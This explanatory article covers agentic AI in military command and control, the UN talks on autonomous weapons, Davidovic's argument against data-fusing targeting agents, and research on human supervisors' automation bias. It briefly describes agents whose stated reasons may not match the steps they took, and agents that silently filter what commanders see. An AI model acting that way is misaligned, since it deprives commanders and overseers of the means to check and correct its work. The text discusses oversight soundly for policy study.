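# Agentic AI in military use: assurance and the risk of escalation in crises

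## What agentic military systems are and what they are used for

Agentic AI in military use means armed forces' use of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several steps and choose their own information sources and tools along the way. Most are built around a language model. Armed forces want them chiefly for command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces. Staffs doing this work spend their time reading reports, comparing options and drafting orders. Two recurring questions in the debate about these agents are what a military would have to show before it relied on one, and whether agents, and the autonomous weapons they may direct, would make a crisis between states worse or calmer.

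### How an agent works

Given a goal, an AI agent drafts a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, it repeats this cycle until it meets the goal or reaches a limit that somebody has set.

Suppose a frigate breaks down and a naval staff officer has to fill the gap. The officer types an instruction telling an AI agent to cover the frigate's patrol area within 30 hours, without using the convoy escorts or letting any ship arrive with less than 40 per cent fuel. The agent splits this into parts (finding ships, working out arrival times and checking fuel) and queries the fleet's position database, which returns two candidates. A destroyer 400 nautical miles away has 45 per cent fuel. At 20 knots it would arrive in 20 hours, but the passage would reduce its fuel to about 35 per cent, below the officer's limit. A second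 frigate, 560 nautical miles away, has full tanks and would arrive in 28 hours at the same speed.

A simple script would stop there and return the second frigate. The agent first checks a weather service, which forecasts seas that would limit that ship to 16 knots and make the passage take 35 hours. Both candidates are now ruled out, so the agent changes its plan and searches for fuel instead of ships. It finds a tanker near the destroyer's route. The detour adds 60 miles and the refuelling adds three hours, so the destroyer would arrive after 26 hours with fuel to spare. The agent presents this to the officer as an option with a four-hour margin, and the officer decides.

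The agent checked the weather and looked for a tanker without being told to. This ability to choose its own steps makes it useful, but it also makes errors harder to notice. If the tanker's schedule was a day out of date, the error would enter partway through the work, and the finished option would look as sound as a correct one. The full chain of steps, tool uses and intermediate results is called a trajectory.

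Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, list five functions of agents: planning, reflection, tool use, collaboration and memory. The agent in the naval example needed only the first three. Collaboration would let it hand the tanker search to another agent, and memory would let it carry the 40 per cent fuel rule into next week's task, even if the rule no longer applied. Rickli and Knappe also distinguish agency from autonomy, though people often treat them as the same. Autonomy is the power to act independently, while agency is a matter of degree and grows with the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, with independent execution and with the ability to adapt. A moored sea mine is autonomous because it explodes without a human command, but it has almost no agency.

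*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of an agentic system. The first is the model, which interprets and reasons. The second is the agent, which consists of the model, its memory, its tools and the software loop that runs them. The third is the deployed system, which includes several agents, their human operators and the organisation around them. Faults can arise at any level, and good test results for the model do not show how the agent or the deployed system will behave.

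Sellers use the word "agentic" much more loosely. In *Lost in Definition*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the definitions that leading technology firms and consultancies publish. Autonomy was the only feature they all required, and they disagreed about what counted as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. A military buyer whose contract asks only for "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive a search assistant, or a system with more freedom to act than the buyer realised.

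### Advising, tasking and engaging

Public debate about "military AI" runs together three jobs that carry very different risks.

Some agents only inform a person or recommend a course of action, as the naval agent did, which makes them decision-support systems. Others task machines by sending orders to sensors and uncrewed vehicles, such as telling a radar where to look or a group of boats where to patrol. Even a tasking agent that controls no weapons can move vehicles close to another state's forces.

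Autonomous weapons, once someone has activated them, select and engage targets without further human action. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or kinds of target, that a person has selected. Neither type needs a language model. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar emissions and dives on their source, dates from the 1990s. The main US rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers both types but not staff software that drafts options.

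One installation can combine all three jobs, so a commander can learn little from its label. CSIS suggests asking instead where a system fits in the workflow (whether it generates options, routes information or executes decisions), what it may start by itself, and what needs a person's approval.

Even an agent that only advises can shape a strike. For example, a headquarters might be searching for mobile missile launchers along a coast. Overnight, its sensors log 240 possible sightings. An agent merges the duplicates, checks the rest against other files and shows the commander three sites, ranked by confidence. Aircraft can stay overhead for another twenty minutes. The commander approves the first site and a pilot bombs it. People made the decision and carried it out, but the agent's search determined which three sites the commander saw. If the agent used a two-year-old list of military buildings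 and missed a newer register that shows the first site as a market, the commander would have seen no sign of the error.

Intelligence officers have always filtered what commanders see, sometimes badly. I think most staff officers would agree that agentic systems differ from them in how easily anyone can question the filtering.

A commander can ask an officer why a site is missing from the list and expect a reason. An agent will also give a reason, but it may not match the steps the agent took. CSIS warns that a planning assistant may also reduce a staff's debate about the proper course of action and make it unclear who is responsible for a bad one.

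### American programmes

The most prominent advisory system is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense adopted in 2025) launched in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The department named two participating companies, Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir's software underlies the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that US forces used in the 2026 Iran war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the platform's number of users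 had doubled since January. Lumbra, a newer firm led by veterans of the military and intelligence services, supplies software for coordinating agents. The department did not name the databases or language models that Agent Network uses.

According to the official statement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders "remain in charge of every decision". If so, it is an advisory system. The statement does not rule out finding, ranking and proposing targets, which is all that the agent in the missile-launcher example did. The department's January plans for the project also covered work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Both descriptions can be accurate if agents prepare each step and a person approves it. In that case, a great deal depends on the quality of the options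 and of the approval. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but did not state what standard the system must meet.

Outsiders disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the fragment of text it processes at a time. Sikka argues that the model must sometimes produce false answers to problems that need more computation than this limit allows. The argument is sound for a model working unaided but weaker for an agent, which can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program, as the naval agent could do by leaving its routing to a chart system.

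Measured performance has also improved quickly. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites figures from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research. In 2023, models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, that task length had passed 16 hours, the longest the group can reliably measure. The same records show that ability is uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. For a commander, this unevenness is arguably a bigger problem than limited ability, because a model that succeeds at hard tasks may still fail at easy ones.

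A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices are building their own agents. The official expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Agent Network is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Two others concern fighting directly. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of using AI in combat, and Ender's Foundry develops simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, serve the whole department. The first gives staff access to commercial models, and the second is meant to produce a method for building office agents. According to Nichols, GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users within six months.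 Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of two more commercial models in August.

The rules around the projects matter more for assurance than the projects themselves. In the memorandum, sent to all Department of War commands (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered that the department be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First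 Agenda*, warned contractors that this requirement may conflict with the safety guardrails and usage policies common in commercial AI.

One argument for the 30-day rule is that an old model may be weaker and less robust than its successor. But replacing the model inside an agent can change how the agent plans and which tools it picks, so a unit that finishes testing an agent in March could be using one that behaves differently in April. The promise of rigorous testing made in June has to be reconciled with the timetable set in January.

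Some agents are already in use in narrower roles. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for defending networks. DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that the team trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gradually lets them work on the Army's own network. Human operators there check the agents' output and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had strayed outside its limits and that the command intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This is a sensible way to build trust, provided that agents that behave well under tight limits will still do so when the limits are loosened. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that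 technical specialists sat beside Transportation Command staff during the Iran war and prototyped dozens of applications.

Tasking is at an earlier stage. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, opened a contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator". The unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes software that takes a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and translates it into commands for vehicles of any make. A commander might tell it to search the strait before dawn, keep two boats in reserve and stay outside territorial waters. The orchestrator would have to turn that into routes, speeds and sensor settings for each vehicle, and revise them if a boat failed.

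Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, said that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This is difficult because the human does not see how the system turns a sentence into forty sets of instructions. The contest also moves towards weapons. DroneDJ (2026) reported five phases, which begin with software alone, go on to sharing information about targets and end with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". The prize pays for prototypes, so it does not show that any fleet takes orders this way.

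The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command for such machines. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in its draft defence bill. Hegseth announced the Pentagon's version on 30 September. It would be the twelfth combatant command, the top tier of US operational headquarters, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth presented it as a response to the war in Ukraine. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the lesson of that war as the need for a system built to adapt, rather than the merit of any one drone.

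In early December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan, being developed by a small team called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that the team issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon has approved the mission, intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and wants an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, though the team's leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The mission statement concerns building cheap uncrewed systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means making defence cost the enemy more than attack costs the United States. It leaves open how much freedom those systems will have.

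### China, Russia and Ukraine

The public evidence on China is clearer about its intentions than about whether it has fielded agents. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have since treated AI-assisted command as a central aim. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and advertised it as able to carry out combat-support tasks by itself, but the launch does not show that any military unit uses it. The evidence for uncrewed hardware is firmer. The People's Liberation Army has operated remotely controlled armed drones for years, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing, though the parade did not show how much those machines do without an operator.

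Russia and Ukraine use machine autonomy in daily combat, but most of what they have fielded involves no agent in the sense used here. Ukrainian crews fly small attack drones whose software keeps tracking a target after jamming cuts the radio link. These are semi-autonomous weapons because the pilot has already picked the target. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines reports and sensor data on a shared map, is decision support. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an examination of the Russian V2U drone and described it as able to search for and choose targets alone. That would make it an autonomous weapon, though the description comes from Russia's enemy. Developers in both countries also advertise large coordinated swarms, but there is much less evidence for these than for drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres.

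### The military case for agents

Commanders have more data than their staffs can read. A headquarters that receives thousands of reports overnight will leave most of them unread, and an agent may catch the one that matters. Scale, which sells AI to armed forces and so has an interest in the claim, promises "persistent machine-assisted staff support" that sorts sensor data and stress-tests plans. The need for such support extends well beyond targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department is good at tactical uses of AI but poor at connecting its supply data to plan for a war of 90 or 180 days.

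Officials most often argue for agentic systems on the grounds of speed. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about systems that compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. The argument is strong in cyber defence, because human teams cannot keep pace with automated attacks and Army officials say that adversaries already use the technology. It is weaker elsewhere. If an agent finishes a day's search in a minute, the staff can spend the time saved checking the result, or the commander can act almost a day sooner. Which happens depends on orders and habits, so CSIS recommends measuring how agents affect the quality of decisions as well as their tempo.

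The remaining argument for agentic systems is a shortage of people. A force that needs a trained pilot for every drone or robot boat can operate only as many as it has pilots. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) gives this limit as a reason for the contest, whose aim is to let any service member give the orders in plain English. This reduces the need for pilots, but it also leaves fewer trained people watching each machine.

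To accept these gains safely, a force needs assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Richard and colleagues argue that seven properties that make agents useful also make their behavior in tests a less reliable guide to their behavior in the field.

The other concern is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can happen when one side deliberately does something that the other sees as more hostile than the first side expected, or it can result from a malfunction or an unauthorised strike.

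## What human control over force means

Human control is people's ability to understand, direct and stop a system well enough to be answerable for what it does. Nearly every government in the debate on military AI says it wants people to keep some human control. Governments disagree about how much, who should exercise it, and whether it must be exercised at the moment of attack or can be exercised hours earlier. Until they settle these questions, the Pentagon's promise to keep commanders in charge rules out very little.

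### Three formulas

The British group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and campaigners for a treaty still use it. They want the people who use a weapon to know enough about it, in each attack, to foresee what it will do, and to have enough power over it to answer for the result. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN talks in March that accountability is possible only with such control. It called a "functional understanding" of the system a key part of that control but did not say how much understanding is enough.

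US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls mainly on the people who design, test and approve a weapon, and most of it applies before anyone fires. US officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch, without steering the weapon afterwards. They have never specified what level is "appropriate". The wording may change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), says that President Trump signed a memorandum in June ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, and that no new version was public by late September.

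*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft from UN negotiations, called for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. The amount of control depends on the circumstances. The draft did not specify when people must exercise judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked delegations in 2025 whether people could do so indirectly, before a system selects its target.

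Suppose a commander launches a radar-hunting drone to patrol a stretch of coast for two hours and dive on any air-defence radar of a given type. The American formula is probably met if the designers made the drone's behaviour clear and the commander chose the area and time with care. A campaigner would also ask whether the commander knew what else on that coast gives off a similar signal, and whether anyone could call the drone back. Under the UN formula, limits set before launch might be enough over an empty shore, while a busy port might require someone to watch the drone and intervene if needed. In all three formulas, the degree of control required depends on how an adjective is interpreted.

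### In, on and out of the loop

Officials often describe human control in terms of a person's place in the "loop", the steps from finding a target to striking it. With a person in the loop, the system cannot fire until someone approves. With a person on the loop, it fires by itself unless someone stops it in time. With a person out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active.

These labels describe whether a person can approve or stop an attack, but not how much time the person has, what the person knows or whether refusing is a real option. An operator in the loop who must approve or reject 80 proposed targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, which is enough to read a summary but hardly enough to open the images behind it. An operator on the loop may have even less time. If a missile will hit a ship 12 seconds after the radar detects it, and the operator needs 15 seconds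 to understand the display, the operator cannot make an informed decision about whether to stop the ship's defences. By contrast, a submarine crew may identify a lone warship in empty water and fire a torpedo it cannot recall. The crew is out of the loop for the whole of the torpedo's run, but its judgement before firing almost entirely determined what the torpedo would hit.

It is more useful to ask what the person could have changed, given the time and information available. Whether people use that ability is a separate question, and research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, gives reasons to worry. Agents make labels such as "in the loop" even less informative, because one person can be in the loop for one step and out of it for another. In the missile-launcher example, the commander was in the loop for the strike, but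 nobody was in it overnight while the agent chose which sites to show.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group.

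The summer 2026 draft was fairly demanding. According to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), it prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and listed practical measures for exercising human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt this draft or a stronger one.

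The delegations adopted a weakened text. On 3 September In den Bosch removed a paragraph from the December draft on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Switzerland and Brazil said they could accept the result but warned against further cuts. The next day American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.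 Each country brought about ten legal experts, and 谭 adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

The group then adopted its report by consensus, with 128 countries agreeing, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A week later, In den Bosch presented the report and said it still required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The report also still required that people be able to understand a system's use and expected effects.

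The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than it looks. In den Bosch told delegates that it depends on what a system "is capable of doing", not on its makers' intended purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A missile falls outside the definition if officers pick out a particular tank column and the missile chooses one tank within it, but the same missile falls inside if they tell it to attack any tank in the valley. Many armed forces would call the missile semi-autonomous even in the second case, because a person chose the kind of target.

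Turkey joined the consensus after stating for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria, which accepted the same report, insists that humans must always remain in control. The wording fits both positions, which is probably why both countries could accept it.

The next decision was up to the convention's review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia began the week by blocking the agenda on Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and later an instrument with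 binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both attribute the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

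Many states want a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) says 66 of them are parties to the convention. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in 2025. Austria argues that without common rules, each state will interpret the law differently. The Red Cross wants a treaty to go further than the draft and proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026).

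Russia replies that existing law covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States also says existing law is enough. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Britain and China took a middle position in September, welcoming the report and asking for a new mandate that all could accept.

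Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the convention, as other states did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out much of the production it was meant to restrain. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report a sufficient foundation for negotiations despite the cuts, so the report remains useful to anyone who wants to start them elsewhere.

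### Whether the rules reach agents that only advise

Two non-binding processes cover military AI more widely. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Coruña. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that an expert commission advising the summits called for human responsibility from design to use, and contrasts this with the Pentagon's January strategy. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits.

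Both cover decision-support agents, but the UN report mostly does not, because an agent that finds and ranks targets without being able to attack them is not an autonomous weapon under its definition. The capability test might cover an agent connected to armed drones if the combined system could attack unaided, even if officers always chose to approve each strike. The provision most relevant to targeting agents, which required people to review targets identified by AI, was among those cut on 4 September. The American formula has the same gap because its directive covers only weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that states might be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

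The ordinary law of war still applies to the people who plan an attack. They must do what is feasible to check that a target is military, even when software suggested it. But the law does not specify how thoroughly they must check an agent's work. This gap matters most for the agents that armed forces are adopting fastest.

### Davidovic's argument

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks that the gap is worse than an oversight in drafting. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some advisory agents cannot meet the standard of human judgement at all. Her targets are agents built on language models that do data fusion (combining reports from many sensors into one picture) or manage a battle where lives are at stake. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control. The argument runs as follows:

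1. A justified use of force needs human judgement at certain points between finding a target and striking it.
2. Agents that fuse data take over initiative and interpretation at those points.
3. A person who sees only the result cannot supply the missing judgement.
4. Such agents therefore do not belong in lethal targeting.

One of Davidovic's examples shows how this could happen. A commander believes that one truck in a group is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to work out which. No programmer prepared the system for that request. The agent searches all the available sensor data, notices that three cameras recorded a bit of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and reports which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage.

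Suppose there are five trucks, each equally likely at the start to hold the hostage. A camera is four times as likely to pick up blue on the hostage's truck as on any other, and all three sightings are of the third truck. If the agent treats the sightings as independent, it multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and gets odds of 64 to 1 for the third truck against each of the others. With four other trucks, the probability that the third truck holds the hostage is 64 in 68, or about 94 per cent. But if the three cameras all filmed the same scrap of blue tarpaulin, there is only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the probability is 4 in 8, or 50 per cent.

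The commander plans to send soldiers to the third truck and bomb the other four, which are thought to carry fighters. If the hostage is 94 per cent likely to be in the third truck, the plan carries a 6 per cent risk of bombing the hostage. If the likelihood is only 50 per cent, so is the risk. Which figure is right depends on whether the three sightings count as three separate sightings. The agent decided that they did partway through its work, but the commander sees only "truck three, 94 per cent" when approving the plan.

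Davidovic identifies four features of agents that lead to this position, and the truck example illustrates all of them. The agent takes initiative, so it might send a drone to look again at the third truck and never at the fifth. It interprets what it observes, and here it takes a patch of blue for clothing. It breaks goals into smaller ones, so "which truck has the hostage?" may become "which truck most likely has the hostage?", although the commander needed to know which trucks were safe to bomb. It also remembers an earlier convoy, which might lead it to look for less evidence this time.

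### Whether the premises hold

Davidovic supports the first premise with four reasons that people give for wanting human judgement: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. These reasons call for different kinds of control, but she finds that they all require at least that a human judgement be a key part of any explanation of why a particular target was hit. This modest standard does not require a person to make every decision.

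Safety is the weak point in Davidovic's argument for human judgement. If judgement is required only for the sake of safety, anything safer could replace it. Suppose a staff at the end of a night shift misidentifies six vehicles in every hundred and an agent misidentifies three. Insisting on the staff would then lead to more deaths. Davidovic herself thinks agents would probably choose sensors better than people do. Her argument still stands, because safety is one of four reasons and a lower error rate does not settle who answers for the three mistakes. Even so, a commander could reasonably accept some blurring of responsibility to halve the number of wrong targets. But the agent's advantage would have to hold up in the field. A tired staff's mistakes also tend to be scattered, while an agent used in twenty headquarters could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

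A soldier might object to the second premise that human staffs also interpret orders and filter what commanders see. If such filtering destroyed a commander's judgement, no general with a staff could have exercised any. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect had a gun and was near the scene, but leaves out a video alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, and the officer's omission explains this far more than who signed the papers does.

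The comparison shows how much power a filter has. It also shows that when a person does the filtering, a court can still question and punish someone for it. When an agent does it, the commander gives up judgement that no other person takes on. This difference is a good answer to the objection where responsibility is concerned, but it does not settle whether a person or an agent would filter more accurately, since a careless officer's mistakes can kill the same people as an agent's.

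The second premise also depends on how engineers build the agent. Davidovic says that even when programmers write explicit rules about when to consult a person, the language model has to interpret them. This is true of rules given to the model as instructions, but ordinary software outside the model can enforce a rule without interpreting it, for example by keeping any truck off the strike list until a person has opened the original images. Davidovic herself recommends such components. However, each one takes away some of the initiative for which armed forces wanted an agent.

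Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, and Davidovic answers three objections to it. One is that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they build and test the agent. Turkey extends this idea to commanders by reading the UN text as allowing systems to act within limits that a person has authorised. Davidovic replies that the agent turns intentions into smaller goals and revises them as conditions change, until neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains the outcome.

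This reply is stronger when the limits leave less choice to the weapon. The submarine crew chose a lone ship in empty water, so the torpedo had only one thing to hit and their judgement explains the result. If a commander confines an agent to one road and two hours of darkness, those limits explain why nobody died in the next village, but not why the agent picked the third truck out of five.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic answers that no person could follow so many steps in real time, so a second AI system would have to do the monitoring. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the monitoring worked rather than whether a truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether that could be enough. Her reply seems too strong in one respect, because a supervisor need not check every step. In the hostage case, it would have taken a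 few seconds to compare the three pictures and see whether they showed the same piece of cloth. But it is hard to know in advance which of several hundred steps to check.

The remaining objection is that a human makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies that reasoning over data an agent has selected is not human judgement in any substantive sense. This is convincing when the commander has only the agent's answer and a minute to act. It is much less convincing when the commander has time to look at the original pictures and can order a fresh search by people who have not seen the agent's answer. The third premise therefore depends on working conditions, and for an advisory agent, whoever designs the headquarters partly controls them.

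The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Davidovic draws. It counts against open-ended agents whose users cannot examine the choices that matter before force is used. An agent with tight limits and evidence that users can inspect could pass her minimum test.

### Why Davidovic does not call for a ban

Davidovic argues that these agents cannot be used justifiably, but she considers a ban unrealistic because companies already use such agents for similar work, armed forces are paying for military versions, and language models have entered military use. She describes Lattice, a platform from the company Anduril that fuses data from thousands of sensors, as the kind of platform such agents could run, but says there is no public evidence that it is built around one.

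Events in Geneva support her pessimism. States there could not keep the word "reliable" in a non-binding report, so they are unlikely to outlaw a way of sorting sensor data. A ban would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who saw a list of ranked targets on a screen could not tell what kind of software had ranked them.

Even if a ban is unrealistic, Davidovic says that whether these agents ought to be banned in an ideal world remains worth answering. In the meantime, she wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard in places where it cannot work. A person's sign-off at the end of the process would be "window dressing" there, and could draw attention away from measures that help. She proposes controls that a language model does not interpret and new testing methods, including tests of people and machines working together. She also wants limits on how far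 human judgement may be removed from the outcome, depending on why people wanted that judgement.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with Davidovic's first premise, that human judgement is necessary for a justified use of force. If that is true, better testing makes the agents less dangerous but doesn't make their use justified. The premise is too strong if testing and hard limits can achieve what people wanted from human judgement. Davidovic could reply that the measures are second best, given that militaries will use the agents anyway.

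## Whether people catch the errors of the systems they supervise

Every formula for human control assumes that a person reviewing a machine's work will notice its errors. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly on civilian automation in cockpits and medical software. They have found that people sometimes accept bad advice they could have checked and sometimes reject good advice. How often they do either depends heavily on the conditions they work under.

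### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues conclude from this research that a supervisor needs to know what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends. The supervisor also needs awareness of the surrounding situation, authority to intervene, and enough time to act before harm results. The workload must be manageable too, because people supervise worse when they watch several vehicles or agents at once.

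Suppose an AI agent directs six uncrewed boats in a strait and sends one after an unidentified contact, towards another state's territorial waters. To stop the boat in time, the watch officer has to know that the agent loses track of the boundary when chart data are missing. The officer also has to know that a foreign patrol ship is close by, that a watch officer may recall a boat without waking the captain, and that four minutes remain before the boat crosses the boundary. An officer who knows all of this except the agent's problem with missing chart data will see a boat on an ordinary course and have no reason to act.

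It is hard for an officer to keep an accurate understanding of how an agent behaves, because its behaviour can change as its memory fills, and what the officer learned in training goes out of date. Richard and colleagues report that displays showing a system's reasoning often improve operators' awareness and accuracy, but that explanations can also deepen over-reliance, especially when they are hard to read or merely make an answer sound plausible. Early studies find that people overseeing software and web agents check the agents' work selectively, using rules of thumb.

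### Why reliable automation can leave people worse at recovering

An officer whose software makes a mistake in one case out of ten will see errors on every shift and learn to recognise them, but an officer whose software errs once in a thousand cases may go weeks without seeing one. The second officer's attention moves to other work, and when an error comes, the officer has to work out what the system was doing before correcting the error. Richard and colleagues summarise the research as showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces awareness of the situation and worsens recovery when the automation fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

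Inattention is only part of the explanation, because deferring to a reliable machine is often reasonable. A system might correctly judge whether a vehicle is military 99 times in 100, and an officer 90 times in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 108 of every 1,000 vehicles. The system will be right in 99 of those cases and the officer in nine. An officer who always defers will therefore be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements, but will catch none of the system's ten errors. Never deferring would catch nine of those errors but reject 99 correct answers.

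To separate the nine from the 99, the officer needs time to look at the original image or a report from another source. If a headquarters gives its officers only the system's verdict and twenty seconds to review it, it has more or less chosen to have them defer to the system.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

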